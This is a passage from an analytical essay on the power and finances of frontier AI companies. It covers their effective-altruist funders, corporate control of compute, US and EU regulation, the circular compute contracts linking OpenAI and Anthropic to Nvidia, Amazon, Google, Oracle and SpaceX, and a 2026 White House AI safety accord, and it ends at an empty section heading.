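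OpenAI opened as a non-profit that December with $1 billion in pledges, and received a little over $130 million of it in donations. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million of this (Open Philanthropy 2017). It was the largest foundation associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. In return, its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw the organization's safety and governance work with one other board member. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising the foundation at the time.

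Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the company as a response to the compromises OpenAI made as it turned from a research institution into a product company. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, which included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, another prominent effective altruist, led a round of $580 million, a few months before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025.

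The same few people are part of the history of all three firms, but their money mattered to different degrees. Thiel provided most of DeepMind's first funds, and Anthropic raised nearly all its early capital from investors with ties to the community or its ideas. Open Philanthropy's grant was less than a quarter of the donations OpenAI received. The community still argues about what the grant achieved. In the forum thread *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt said it was quite likely the foundation's best grant in terms of the good it did, while others think OpenAI has made the world more dangerous.

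Hostile and friendly accounts of the AI safety community agree about where it grew. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which criticizes AI safety for anti-Blackness, describes an insular community with overlapping funders that developed mainly outside academia. The paper also draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics. That claim is much more contested, but where the ideas came from does not affect who controlled the people who held them.

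In Mann's terms, this was an early form of ideological power. The idea that AI could transform or end human life brought philosophers, programmers and investors from separate networks into a new one. The founders worked in a gap between universities, governments and large companies, but their money came from investors who had made their fortunes in the previous generation of technology businesses, through PayPal, Skype, Facebook and cryptocurrency.

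### Research moves into companies

In 2018 a university laboratory could have built OpenAI's first GPT model, which needed only a handful of graphics chips. By 2025, according to Transformer, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6 percent. Companies and universities made five together, and universities alone made one. The count uses a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group whose staff pick models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being widely cited. Other people would pick a somewhat different list, and company marketing may make a model more likely to be included than an obscure academic one. But a different reasonable selection would be very unlikely to bring universities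 close to parity with companies.

Computing capacity is harder to count, since nobody has to report it. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements, existing rankings and the web for every system with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine of its day. They multiplied the number of chips in each system by the chip's theoretical top speed and totaled the results by type of owner. Companies' share of the total rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 percent.

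Pilz and colleagues have data on only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but they believe the overall pattern is broadly representative. If it is wrong, it probably understates the companies' share, because Google designs its own chips and publishes very little about how many it has installed. Secret government machines would have the opposite effect, though few people think they are on that scale.

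Governments kept building supercomputers throughout this period. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that the public sector's total computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, against 2.7 for companies. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 chips. By May 2025 the largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. The hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, about a thousandth of annual US government spending, so Washington could have afforded a similar machine. It lost the lead because no part of the government had decided that it needed a machine for training general-purpose AI.

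### Public science and older companies

Others developed most of the science the companies used. University researchers designed the first artificial neural networks and worked out the main ways to train them, often with public money. The US Air Force paid for early work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded a Stanford project on using graphics chips for general computation, and its lead developer then took the idea to Nvidia. Canada's government supported neural-network research when the approach was out of fashion.

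Paying for the science did not give governments a say in what people did with it, because researchers published their results and anyone could use them. The Air Force had no more control over DeepMind than the Roman army had over the preachers who used its roads. Government funding therefore doesn't undermine the premise that these firms grew in a gap.

The older technology companies' early role in AI is a much stronger objection. Google and Facebook were hiring leading neural-network researchers by 2013, and in 2017 Google's staff published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that a handful of powerful companies did not merely take AI over but made the field what it is. It reasons that since about 2012 the surest way to improve a model has been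 to use more data and more chips, which favors the companies that already have the most of both.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it, mostly from these same companies. So when research left public institutions, much of what it needed came to belong to corporations that were already powerful.

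Those corporations were also confronting governments before most people had heard of language models. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe Australia's attempt in 2021 to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement. They also compare the $183 billion revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, with national output and rank it as the 54th-richest country. They call the comparison conservative, but it overstates Alphabet's relative size, because revenue includes the cost of bought-in materials, which national output excludes.

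AI Now's account does not easily explain the early 2020s. Google had the transformer, more chips and more researchers, yet OpenAI, with a few hundred employees, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried to respond. Incumbents who controlled the field would not have been caught unprepared. Three of the six companies that AI Now lists as the key players (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) were founded in 2015 or later. The developers have not simply merged into the cloud business either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as advertising systems, smaller AI companies and other cloud customers.

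### The law, then and now

When DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began, nobody in the United States or the European Union needed a licence to train an AI model of any size, but general laws did apply. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy for about a month while it met the authority's demands. The authority's powers covered personal data, not how capable a model could be.

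The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, over resistance from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect their own AI companies. The first American rule was an executive order of October 2023, in which President Biden required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

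| Period | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2022 | No binding rule on frontier models | No binding rule on frontier models |
| 2023 to 2024 | Biden's reporting order, from October 2023 | AI Act in force from August 2024, but its duties for these models not yet applicable |
| December 2026 | Executive order on government access before release; California's safety law | AI Act duties, with fines |

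The European rules are more complete. Since August 2025 the developer of any general-purpose model has had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine offenders up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

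California's law, in effect since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety plan and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, Fried describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 as requiring American companies to give the federal government access to their newest models before public release. An executive order is a weak foundation because the next president can cancel it with a signature, as happened to Biden's order on AI.

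Meanwhile, the companies wrote rules for themselves. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. *Pathways to AGI* calls the policy the most serious attempt at self-regulation in the field, while *Whose Safety?* objects that companies design such policies internally, with no democratic deliberation. The law that medieval merchants made for their fairs could also be described as serious self-regulation, designed internally and without democratic deliberation.

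### Silence and permission

Governments left AI alone partly on purpose. An October 2016 White House report relayed a consensus among those consulted that broad regulation of AI research would be inadvisable at that time. In 2020 the first Trump administration told federal agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hamper AI. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license powerful models, but Congress did not create one.

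Leaving a gap open on purpose comes close to delegation, but delegation gives a chosen party special rights or a public function. Elizabeth I's charter named the merchants who could trade with the East and shut everyone else out. Congress, by staying silent, gave OpenAI the same freedom as everyone else and no public function. Altman's licensing proposal would have come much closer to delegation, since a licence has a particular holder and the government can attach conditions or refuse to renew it.

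Before ChatGPT, legislators mostly did not know what they were permitting by not legislating. The 2016 report dealt at length with driverless cars and drones, but gave little sign that OpenAI, then a small non-profit, and DeepMind would be the companies to watch. From 2023 on, legislators did know. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order, removing a rule that the companies were already following, and the White House said it wanted American firms to lead the world.

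Frontier AI companies did most of their growing after governments had noticed them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. OpenAI therefore added roughly 94 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025 after Biden's order and after the EU had agreed on the outline of its AI Act. It began in a gap, but officials watched and mostly approved as it became large.

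There is one good piece of evidence on whether governments could have stopped these firms from growing. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fried writes that the government lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after the company agreed to stronger safeguards and to early government access to future models. Washington was able to use an old power, export control, against an AI company overnight, and the company obeyed. This makes the firms' freedom to operate look like a revocable privilege. But the order covered only two models for a few weeks, and the government has not yet learned what the consequences of permanently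 shutting down a whole company would be.

### Firm by firm

DeepMind grew in a gap between institutions for about three years, until Google bought it in January 2014, for $600 million by Hodson's account. Its founders tried to keep some independence. Hodson reports, from an anonymous source, a contract that would give control of any human-level AI to an ethics board on which all three founders reportedly sat. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, which left it dependent on Google's willingness to keep funding it, and in 2023 Google merged it with its own AI group. The sale gave Hassabis a parent company with plenty of cash, which Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) counts as an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. It also let an older institution direct the laboratory while it grew, so DeepMind fails the gap test after the sale.

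OpenAI fits better. No older institution planned it, and its founders wanted to keep AI out of Google's hands. Amazon's cloud division was among the original backers and Microsoft became a major investor in 2019, but neither chose what OpenAI worked on while it was developing its first language models. Its later growth relied heavily on Microsoft's data centers, which weakens the case, though this bears more on whether OpenAI has means of its own than on whether it grew in a gap.

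Judged by its origins, Anthropic has the strongest case for having grown in a gap, since its founders, early money and stated purpose came largely from the AI safety community. By 2021, however, large companies were already racing to build language models, so Anthropic opened a new space beside OpenAI more than it found an empty one. *Pathways to AGI* traces its vulnerability to Amazon's later investment.

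Meta's AI group clearly did not grow in a gap, because it has always been a department of an established company. xAI is harder to classify. Musk founded it in 2023 with a fortune made elsewhere, when frontier laboratories were already familiar. But Epoch AI notes that it was the only major stand-alone developer to own most of the computing power it used, until Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI.

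In China the rules and the firms appeared at about the same time. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, and from August of that year companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public had to follow state rules on content, with security assessments for services that could sway public opinion. Quartz, summarizing the AI Index, reports that government guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, but that total covers AI companies of every kind, so it doesn't show how much the state spent on frontier models. DeepSeek comes closest of the Chinese developers to having grown in a gap. It came out of a hedge fund whose founder paid for the research himself, and officials seem to have taken little notice until its models became famous in January 2025. Still, it had room only as long as the authorities did not care, because the party-state could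 have stepped in at any point without having to get past a court or a legislature.

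## Compute alliances as a power network

DeepSeek's founder could pay for research out of his own hedge fund. OpenAI and Anthropic needed far more money than any founder had, and much of it came from the companies that sell them computing power. These suppliers are now also the laboratories' shareholders and lenders, and several sell rival models. So whether the two laboratories control their own resources depends largely on the terms of a few dozen contracts.

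AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts for computing power at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Microsoft is the next largest buyer, with $70.9 billion. The totals are rough because they include upper limits that a buyer may never reach. Anthropic's own figure for its purchase and lease obligations is higher, at $900.9 billion.

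### The supply chain

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and it ships a few dozen a year. TSMC uses them, mostly in Taiwan, to make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Its customers include Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips to other companies, and Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centers. A laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC's factories.

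Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that, a little more than twice as much as a year earlier.

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle lease many of their data centers from developers, who borrow against the leases to pay for construction. AI laboratories have started leasing sites too. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, has recorded a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. Cloud companies also buy electricity under long contracts. In 2024 Microsoft signed a twenty-year deal that will restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and in 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania until 2042.

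Money from the Persian Gulf entered mainly through Stargate, a data-center venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with an investment target of $500 billion. Its founding investors were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese group SoftBank and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. MGX has also bought stakes in three direct competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A Stargate campus of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is planned for Abu Dhabi.

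The table lists the two laboratories' main ties. Most of the contract figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (AIStockWire, Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Forkast describes AMD's investment in Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | $250 billion of cloud purchases (October 2025); held about 27 percent of the shares at that date | At least $44.9 billion of cloud purchases by May 2033; up to $5 billion invested (November 2025) |
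| **Amazon** | About $138 billion of cloud purchases; up to $50 billion invested (February 2026) | At least $110.0 billion of cloud purchases by April 2036; $5.0 billion invested (April 2026), plus older loans |
| **Google** | Some cloud capacity | At least $121.3 billion of cloud purchases by July 2033; $10.0 billion invested (March 2026) |
| **Oracle** | About $300 billion of capacity (2025) | None on the tally |
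| **SpaceX, owner of xAI** | None on the tally | Up to $120.5 billion of capacity by 2029 |
| **Nvidia** | $30 billion invested (February 2026); guarantee of $105 billion of rent (August 2026) | Up to $10 billion invested (November 2025) |
| **Broadcom** | Joint design of a custom chip (October 2025) | $42 billion of credit for chip rent (March 2026) |
| **AMD** | Gave OpenAI the right to buy up to a tenth of AMD (October 2025) | Up to $5 billion invested, alongside 2 gigawatts of chips |
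| **SoftBank** | About $30 billion invested in 2025, and more since | None |

Nobody outside these companies can see all the ties between them. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings with the US securities regulator and found eighteen ties. Both sides named each other in only four. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, but the tie appears only in Akamai's filings. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same loan notes differ by $15.7 billion. OpenAI has no public filing, so its entries in the table are less certain than Anthropic's.

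### Five billion dollars to Anthropic and back

In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft buys many Nvidia chips for that cloud. Some of each investor's money therefore comes back to it as sales.

The terms between Amazon and Anthropic are public, which makes it possible to follow the money in more detail:

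1. In April 2026 Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares. It had already put in $8 billion since 2023.
2. Anthropic committed to spend at least $110.0 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, or about $11 billion a year. If it spends less, it generally owes Amazon the difference.
3. Amazon promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity.
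4. Amazon counts Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue, and buys chips and buildings to serve it.
5. Amazon also uses Anthropic's models and owes it money for them. When $6.2 billion of old interest-free loans fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct them from those bills instead of waiting for cash.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic could reach $33 billion if it uses its option to invest another $5 billion. That would be 30 percent of the minimum that Anthropic owes Amazon. Google has bought $10.0 billion of Anthropic shares this year and may supply up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic owes it at least $121.3 billion. Anthropic therefore has to pay at least 70 percent of each minimum with money from other sources.

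Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and, instead of cash, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes as rent. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay this rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under the contract, Broadcom adds the 9 percent annual interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. At that rate, $1 billion of rent paid in notes would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years.

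Outside lenders finance some of the hardware. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone raised debt for a company that exists only to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees about $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so the lenders are relying largely on Broadcom's credit. The debt was reportedly meant to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet.

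### Why critics call it circular

The economist Dean Baker, one of the critics, sees nothing wrong with a company investing in a promising customer. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026), he objects that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google comes from those two companies, either directly or because their investment persuaded others to invest. On the figures above, the direct part is at most 30 percent. The indirect part may well be larger, but nobody can measure it.

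When suppliers finance their customers' purchases, sales figures no longer show how many people want the product. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". In an earlier case, around 2000, the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Motorola lent telephone companies the money to buy their equipment, booked the sales as revenue and later wrote off many of the loans.

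The other worry is that the losses would come at the same time. If OpenAI were in trouble, Nvidia would have to honor its guarantee just as its OpenAI shares fell and its chip sales slowed. The International Monetary Fund calls this "wrong-way risk", according to *Is there an AI bubble?*, Will Francis's map of the deals.

Francis reports that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended the deals against the charge that they were circular, saying that Nvidia invests only a little and gets far more back. Nvidia's stakes in its customers stood at $99 billion on its books in July, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. That looks like more than a little, but some of it comes from rising share prices rather than money Nvidia invested. The bigger problem with Huang's comparison is that it leaves out the $105 billion of rent Nvidia has guaranteed for OpenAI, because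 a guarantee costs nothing until somebody defaults.

Headline figures for these deals are also poor evidence for either side. Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for up to $100 billion in September 2025, but in February 2026 Huang said it was "never a commitment" (The News International, *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, 2026). In July reporters wrote of a $250 billion guarantee, but the one the companies signed in August was for $105 billion.

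The strongest evidence for the defenders is that outside customers are paying more. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent roughly two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it spent 55 cents per dollar, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Lucent's customers, by contrast, often had few customers of their own. The big cloud companies also have plenty of cash. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's latest report, notes that this has reduced their need to borrow, although investment may soon outpace the telecommunications boom of the 1990s.

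But the bills are growing as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. Four quarters like Anthropic's third would bring in $68 billion, which would fall short even before salaries. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to meet its obligations, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. The consultancy Bain estimates that the industry's construction plans need an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, and that present uses could reach $1.2 to $1.8 trillion. Bain's forecast could easily be wrong, but the size of the gap explains why both sides think they are right, since the defenders are describing sales so far and the critics the sales that the contracts depend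 on in five years.

### If one company stopped paying

If OpenAI could no longer pay its rent, Oracle would suffer first, since all of its roughly $300 billion on the tally comes from OpenAI and it has been borrowing to build, recently at rates of up to 8.65 percent. Nvidia would owe landlords up to $105 billion, nearly one quarter's revenue. Developers who had borrowed against OpenAI's leases would then struggle to repay.

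The losses would spread beyond the technology industry. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg 2026) summarizes the Federal Reserve's first close study of how companies finance data centers, published in November 2026. Seven large technology companies had more than $1 trillion of signed leases that hadn't started, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that oblige them to pay whether or not they use what they ordered. None of this appears as debt on their balance sheets, and the Fed cautions against comparing it directly with debt. High-yield bond funds and life insurers hold some of the riskier loans to developers. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that in a sell-off "it is hard to know where risk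 resides".

How bad this would be depends on why OpenAI stopped paying. If it had lost customers to Anthropic, then Anthropic, which spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in one quarter, would probably rent the empty data centers, and Oracle would lose some money. If customers no longer wanted to pay for AI, nobody would rent the data centers, and every supplier in the table would be hit at once. Oracle's creditors therefore depend on the industry as a whole at least as much as on OpenAI.

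### Who could cut off whom

Contract values roughly show how much each laboratory depends on its largest supplier. Oracle has about 41 percent of the value of OpenAI's contracts, Microsoft 34 percent and Amazon 19 percent, for a combined 94 percent. These contracts cover the coming years, and Microsoft probably supplies more of OpenAI's compute than Oracle does today, since much of Oracle's capacity was still under construction in 2026. Most of these data centers run on Nvidia's chips, so OpenAI depends more on Nvidia than on any cloud company.

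Microsoft once had much more power over OpenAI than it does now. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. The board gave way within five days. Microsoft had the chips and cash to take over most of OpenAI by hiring its staff, without buying a share. Since then OpenAI has spread its contracts across more suppliers, and in October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI would have failed the test of means in 2023 and comes much closer to passing it now.

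Anthropic's contracts are more evenly spread. Google's minimum is about 18 percent of Anthropic's total, the SpaceX deals are about the same, and Amazon's minimum is 16 percent. Google's real share is probably higher, because it is also among the suppliers of another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity using its chips, due between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that moves work between them, which the company says took years to build. This software makes a supplier's threat to withdraw much weaker.

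The deals with SpaceX are the exception. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic first agreed, in May 2026, to pay $1.25 billion a month. Later agreements raise that to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with $5.6 billion for all of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter. From early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX, a rival developer controlled by Elon Musk, could take away a very large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months. Musk would give up about $37 billion a year by cancelling, which is a strong reason not to, though he has given up money over a quarrel before.

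The other suppliers have less dramatic ways to hurt Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell competing AI products, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders. Google can also delay part of its promised investment if Anthropic misses revenue targets. To reduce its dependence on these competitors, Anthropic has begun a program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners will build and manage data centers for it. But the program will make Anthropic more dependent on creditors, because it will lease the equipment, for $125.2 billion over five years before interest, and Broadcom is its largest source of infrastructure credit.

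AI firms can also put pressure on their suppliers. If OpenAI refused to pay Oracle, Oracle might not survive in its present form. Amazon and Google have built capacity and ordered chips relying on Anthropic's promises. Each side can seriously damage the other, which usually makes both more careful, as it did at the Champagne fairs. That caution wouldn't help much if a supplier ran out of money.

Nvidia could in principle cut off a customer's supply of chips, but Google trains its models on its own chips and Amazon is moving in the same direction. Nobody can replace TSMC or ASML, because a new chip factory takes several years to build and ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines. Neither company has a commercial reason to refuse a good customer, but an earthquake, a war over Taiwan or a government's refusal to grant an export licence could stop the supply.

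Google is the most self-sufficient of the developers. It designs its own chips, runs its own data centers and pays for research with advertising revenue, although it too needs TSMC. OpenAI and Anthropic have their staff, their models and tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but they lease most of their hardware. No single supplier could now be sure of destroying either company, but two or three acting together could. That leaves them less independent than the church was when it outlasted three emperors.

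### One network, several, or a market

The sociologist Janet Vertesi, danah boyd and two colleagues argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026) that the ties themselves are what matters about AI. They describe a "Project of AI", in which financiers and large companies try to build and sustain "networks of power and wealth". They borrow the communication scholar Manuel Castells's idea that the greatest power in an information society is the power to make networks, and that it belongs to the people who set a network's goals and connect it to other networks.

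Vertesi and colleagues argue that the conditions for an AI market partly existed already. By 2022 investors had a great deal of money and had been disappointed by cryptocurrency and the metaverse, so ChatGPT arrived at a convenient moment. Companies also made the market by persuading regulators, customers and one another how it should work. Critics, they think, are drawn away from the deals by five "decoys": arguments about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, whether it disrupts, whether it is safe and how to regulate it. They think these arguments even help the Project along. In 2023, for example, people seeking grants presented their work as about AI, or against it, and so helped to make AI the subject that everyone had to fund.

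They are right that the deals deserve more attention, and the contracts support much of what they describe. Their idea of decoys is harder to accept, because if criticism and regulation both strengthen the Project, it is hard to know what would count as evidence against the idea. Regulation has also exposed more of the network than any critic has. Most of the figures for Anthropic here are public only because American securities law requires a company to disclose its important contracts before it sells shares.

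Overlapping shareholdings lend some support to a stronger view, that the industry is in effect one entity with the appearance of competition. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all have large ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and economists have argued for years about whether airlines compete less when they have shareholders in common. But a single entity needs someone who can give orders. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, though each can waive its own cap, and their new shares carry no votes. Vertesi and colleagues themselves point to Microsoft and OpenAI as partners that behave as "frenemies".

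Compute alliances no longer divide into two rival networks, as they could reasonably be said to in 2023, with Microsoft and OpenAI on one side and Google, Amazon and Anthropic on the other. Microsoft now sells tens of billions of dollars of capacity to Anthropic, Amazon's contracts with OpenAI are larger than its contracts with Anthropic, and Musk rents computers to a competitor of his own AI lab.

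The compute alliances aren't an ordinary market either, because a supplier in one seldom owns part of its customer, lends it the rent and guarantees its lease. Mann's definition allows one network of exchange to contain several chains of command, and the alliances are a network of this kind. Their closest historical parallel is the Hanseatic League, which also had nobody who could sign for all its members. No firm in the alliances holds the position the Medici held in Florence. Cosimo's followers could reach each other only through him, while Nvidia's customers have many contracts with one another. Nvidia is a party to almost a third of the deals on Francis's map, but he chose deals because they were circular, which raises Nvidia's share.

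The network also passes the test of reach. Besides selling abroad, it has joined groups that previously had little to do with each other, including bitcoin miners, life insurers, nuclear operators and the rulers of Abu Dhabi. Mann's bourgeoisie similarly connected townspeople with landowners and rich peasants. Chinese developers are mostly outside the network. They rely on domestic cloud companies and investors such as Alibaba, which holds a large stake in Moonshot. The main thing they share with the American network is a need for Nvidia's chips and TSMC's factories.

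## Can AI firms reorganize states?

The compute alliances connect chip makers to life insurers and Gulf rulers, but a network can reach that far without changing how any government works. Reorganizing a state means changing the structure of its government, not only its policy, as happened when Parliament created the Board of Control to supervise the East India Company. If frontier AI firms can cause similar changes, there should be signs of them in how governments make rules, conduct diplomacy, raise money and choose people.

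### A pledge at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives and signed a safety agreement with six companies. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The agreement is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

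Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
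3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors to receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement has no enforcement mechanism. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. It also sets no deadline and assigns no agency to check compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the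 CIA as the agencies that would catch misuse. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as deception. That power is probably the closest thing to a legal way to enforce the agreement.

President Biden made a similar deal with seven companies in July 2023. Some of those commitments also called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would do the auditing. The 2026 companies have gone a little further. Stan (2026) reported in December that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They will still hire their own auditors. Listed companies do too, but a federal board inspects the firms that audit them.

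The companies had plenty of influence over the text of the accord. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, then circulated a draft. Huang and administration officials helped shape it. Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign.

A chief executive drafted a page that the president signed, which most lobbyists never achieve. But the accord requires only the companies to change their structure, by setting up board committees and audit teams. Trump signed an order the same day that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, but the order did not reorganize any government offices.

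Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people think the alternative was. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball calls the pact a stopgap, since Trump opposes new legislation and Congress cannot agree on any. Johnson said that advances in technology had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete. This suggests that the firms operate where the legislature is slow, but not that they have reorganized it.

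### An office with a 120-day clock

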